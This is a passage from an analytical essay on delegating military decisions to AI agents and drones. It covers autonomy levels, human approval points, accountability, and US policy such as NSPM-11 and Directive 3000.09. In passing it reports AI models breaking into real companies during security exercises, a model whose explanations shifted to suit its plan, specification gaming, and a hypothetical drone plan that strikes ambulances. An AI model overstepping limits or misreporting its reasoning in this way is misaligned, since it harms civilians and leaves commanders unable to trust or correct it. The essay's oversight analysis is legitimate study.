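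This is the most useful idea in the article, though the tests would have to be much larger. An agent that succeeds only 61 percent of the time would pass six out of six tests about one time in twenty. The basement, which Nichols calls a hobby, is weaker support. A mistake there costs him some money, but no enemy is trying to deceive his agents and no neighbouring unit depends on them.

He also wants units to field models they control themselves. That would matter for delegation, because an agent running on a company's own computer can keep working after the link to a distant data centre fails.

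Nichols, like Jensen and Kwon, sums up mission command as centralized planning and decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that execution is decentralized in any army, including Russia's, and argues that only the intent should come from the centre. By this stricter standard, a drone that flies a planned route to a listed target is only executing, however sophisticated it is. It becomes something like a subordinate when it is allowed to choose a different plan.

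### The case against

Annett and Giordano (2025), two scholars at the National Defense University in Washington, object to giving machines that freedom. Their paper, *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, responds to an article that praised the "emergent intelligent behavior" of commercial agents. They argue that military operations need predictability and a chain of command in which someone is accountable. An AI system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm".

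An action that nobody anticipated is not necessarily insubordinate. When a captain finds the bridge down and fords the river, the U.S. Army calls it disciplined initiative, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. "Insubordination" also suggests defiance, whereas the Claude models that broke into real companies during security exercises mostly misjudged where they were.

The worry behind the phrase is reasonable, however. A machine with enough freedom to find the ford could also do something disastrous, and its commander has few ways of telling in advance which it will do. Annett and Giordano's objection is strongest where the machine lacks the background that officers share, and for now machines lack it nearly everywhere.

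They also doubt that a record of the machine's reasoning would solve the problem. A log can show which data the system weighed most heavily, but that is not a justification for using force. And they value a commander's ability to slow things down, because two opposing automated systems, each built to react quickly, could escalate a clash before anyone on either side understood it.

Annett and Giordano have proposed an alternative called Synthesized Command and Control. Their paper *Losing the Loop* (2026) divides autonomy into five levels. At the first level, software gathers data and a person decides. At the third, it carries out limited tasks while a person watches and can step in. At the fourth, it selects and executes actions within defined missions, so people exercise judgment in design and authorization. At the fifth, it acts by itself in complex surroundings, and nobody oversees it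 at the moment of action.

*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes that a commander choose an AI system's level of autonomy to suit the risk. The system would have to stop for human approval at set thresholds of escalation, show how it reached its recommendations, and keep a log for auditors. Its software would also include the commander's intent and the operational limits, so that control doesn't depend on occasional human intervention.

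This position is closer to Jensen and Kwon's than the talk of insubordination suggests, since both pairs of writers want the machine to act on the commander's intent. It also requires writing that intent down, which is difficult. Once engineers turn the intent into code, it becomes a specification and is open to specification gaming.

Approval points also depend on a working link. Suppose the battalion commander at the river assigns the valley road to a dozen armed drones, which need approval to fire near the church. Enemy vehicles appear there at half past eight, when the link is down. The drones can hold their fire and let the vehicles through to the mill, or they can fire without approval. Under the Navy's command by negation, silence meant consent, whereas an approval point treats it as refusal. Someone has to choose which rule applies before the drones take off, and that choice may matter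 more than anything else in the order. Refusal seems the better default near a church full of civilians, while consent seems better when missiles are coming at a ship.

### Answerability, trust and the machine's backbrief

Nichols and the sceptics agree that a machine can't be held accountable for what it does. When an army orders a person into a position, that person becomes answerable for what happens there. Nichols accepts that this doesn't work for AI agents, so the commander must own every authority and every risk. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a court can convict a commander but not a robot. The article concedes that people judge machines more harshly than each other, and may reject robot taxis after one accident even if the taxis are safer than human drivers. It still argues that people can legitimately demand someone to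 hold accountable, because this protects them from arbitrary action by the state.

Under mission command, an officer who makes a decision shares the risk of getting it wrong with a commander who will stand by an honest mistake. When a machine makes the decision, the commander bears all the risk. This could centralize command even where the technology allows delegation, because a colonel who will answer for every shot a drone fires has good reason to approve each one personally.

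The opposite could also happen. An autonomous weapon has designers, testers, officials who approved it and a commander who sent it out, and after a disaster each can blame the others. Annett and Giordano list this diffusion of responsibility as the main risk at their fourth level. Which tendency prevails will depend a lot on the first few investigations and on whether "the system was approved" is accepted as an excuse.

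Trust changes in a similar way. Army doctrine treats trust as mutual, but a machine has no career and doesn't need to believe that its commander will stand by it. That leaves only the commander's trust in the machine, which becomes a judgment about its reliability. Nichols suggests building this trust by observing how agents perform when they are cut off from their commander. This is the right condition to test because it's when the commander most needs to rely on them. But the resulting record applies only to one version of the software and one set of sensors, so after a major update the commander has to build trust again, much as they would after an experienced captain was replaced.

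Jensen and Kwon's feedback step is the closest thing to a machine backbrief in these proposals, but it would give the commander information mostly about feasibility. The drones at the river might report a 90 percent chance of stopping every vehicle on the valley road because their plan includes hitting the ambulances. A captain's backbrief is meant to reveal that kind of misunderstanding.

A more useful version would resemble Shattuck's rehearsals. The staff would put the drones' software through situations that the order doesn't cover:

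- An ambulance comes down the road with the enemy column.
- Friendly vehicles retreat toward the mill.
- The enemy halts two kilometres short and waits.
- The link fails at seven and hasn't come back by noon.

The commander would then compare what the software does in each case with what he wants. The staff should judge the software by its actions, not its explanations, which can shift to suit its plan, as Claude Mythos 5's did. A simulator could run each case hundreds of times in an hour, but it contains only the surprises that somebody thought to include, so the commander would still be guessing about the rest.

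### Who decides under American policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. On a natural reading, this definition excludes an AI agent, regardless of what Nichols calls it.

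The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A drone that has lost its link is not controllable in the ordinary sense, at least until it returns. If the Pentagon reads the requirement strictly, it will hold back the machines that would be most useful under jamming. If it accepts limits set before launch as a form of control, the requirement allows a good deal of delegation.

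Commanders and agency heads stay accountable "at every level of command", but that phrase comes from a sentence about civil liberties, privacy and the Constitution, which doesn't settle who must approve a strike. Another clause takes companies out of the chain of command. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

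The rules on strikes are in a separate document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. According to the department's summary, such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

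That wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) explains that certain senior officials also oversee the development, testing and fielding of these weapons, with some exceptions. Approval of a type of weapon is therefore highly centralized in Washington, but a commander decides when to use it, and target selection can be left to the weapon itself. Allies' rules are about as loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight".

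The 90-day period ended on 3 September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. People had been arguing about its contents since June. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile itself. Otherwise, a program could choose every target for a fleet of simple drones and avoid the review that a single sophisticated drone would get. This argument is strong because the software would make the decision. However, the proposed wording covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only allocates ammunition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

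Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such accidents in systems the military had rushed into use. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about human judgment into its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by rewriting its directive.

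A written rule may not change much in practice. A congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The Pentagon is also planning a new headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. A four-star officer will lead it, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous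 Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

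The plan would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, but Hegseth presented it as a way to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. These aims could be compatible, because the decisions he had in mind seem to be about buying and adapting equipment. A platoon might choose and modify its own drones while the new command sets the standards, career paths and software. The command's approved mission is likewise to build and sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. Published accounts of the plan do not specify whether the head of the new command, a regional commander or a captain would approve a strike.
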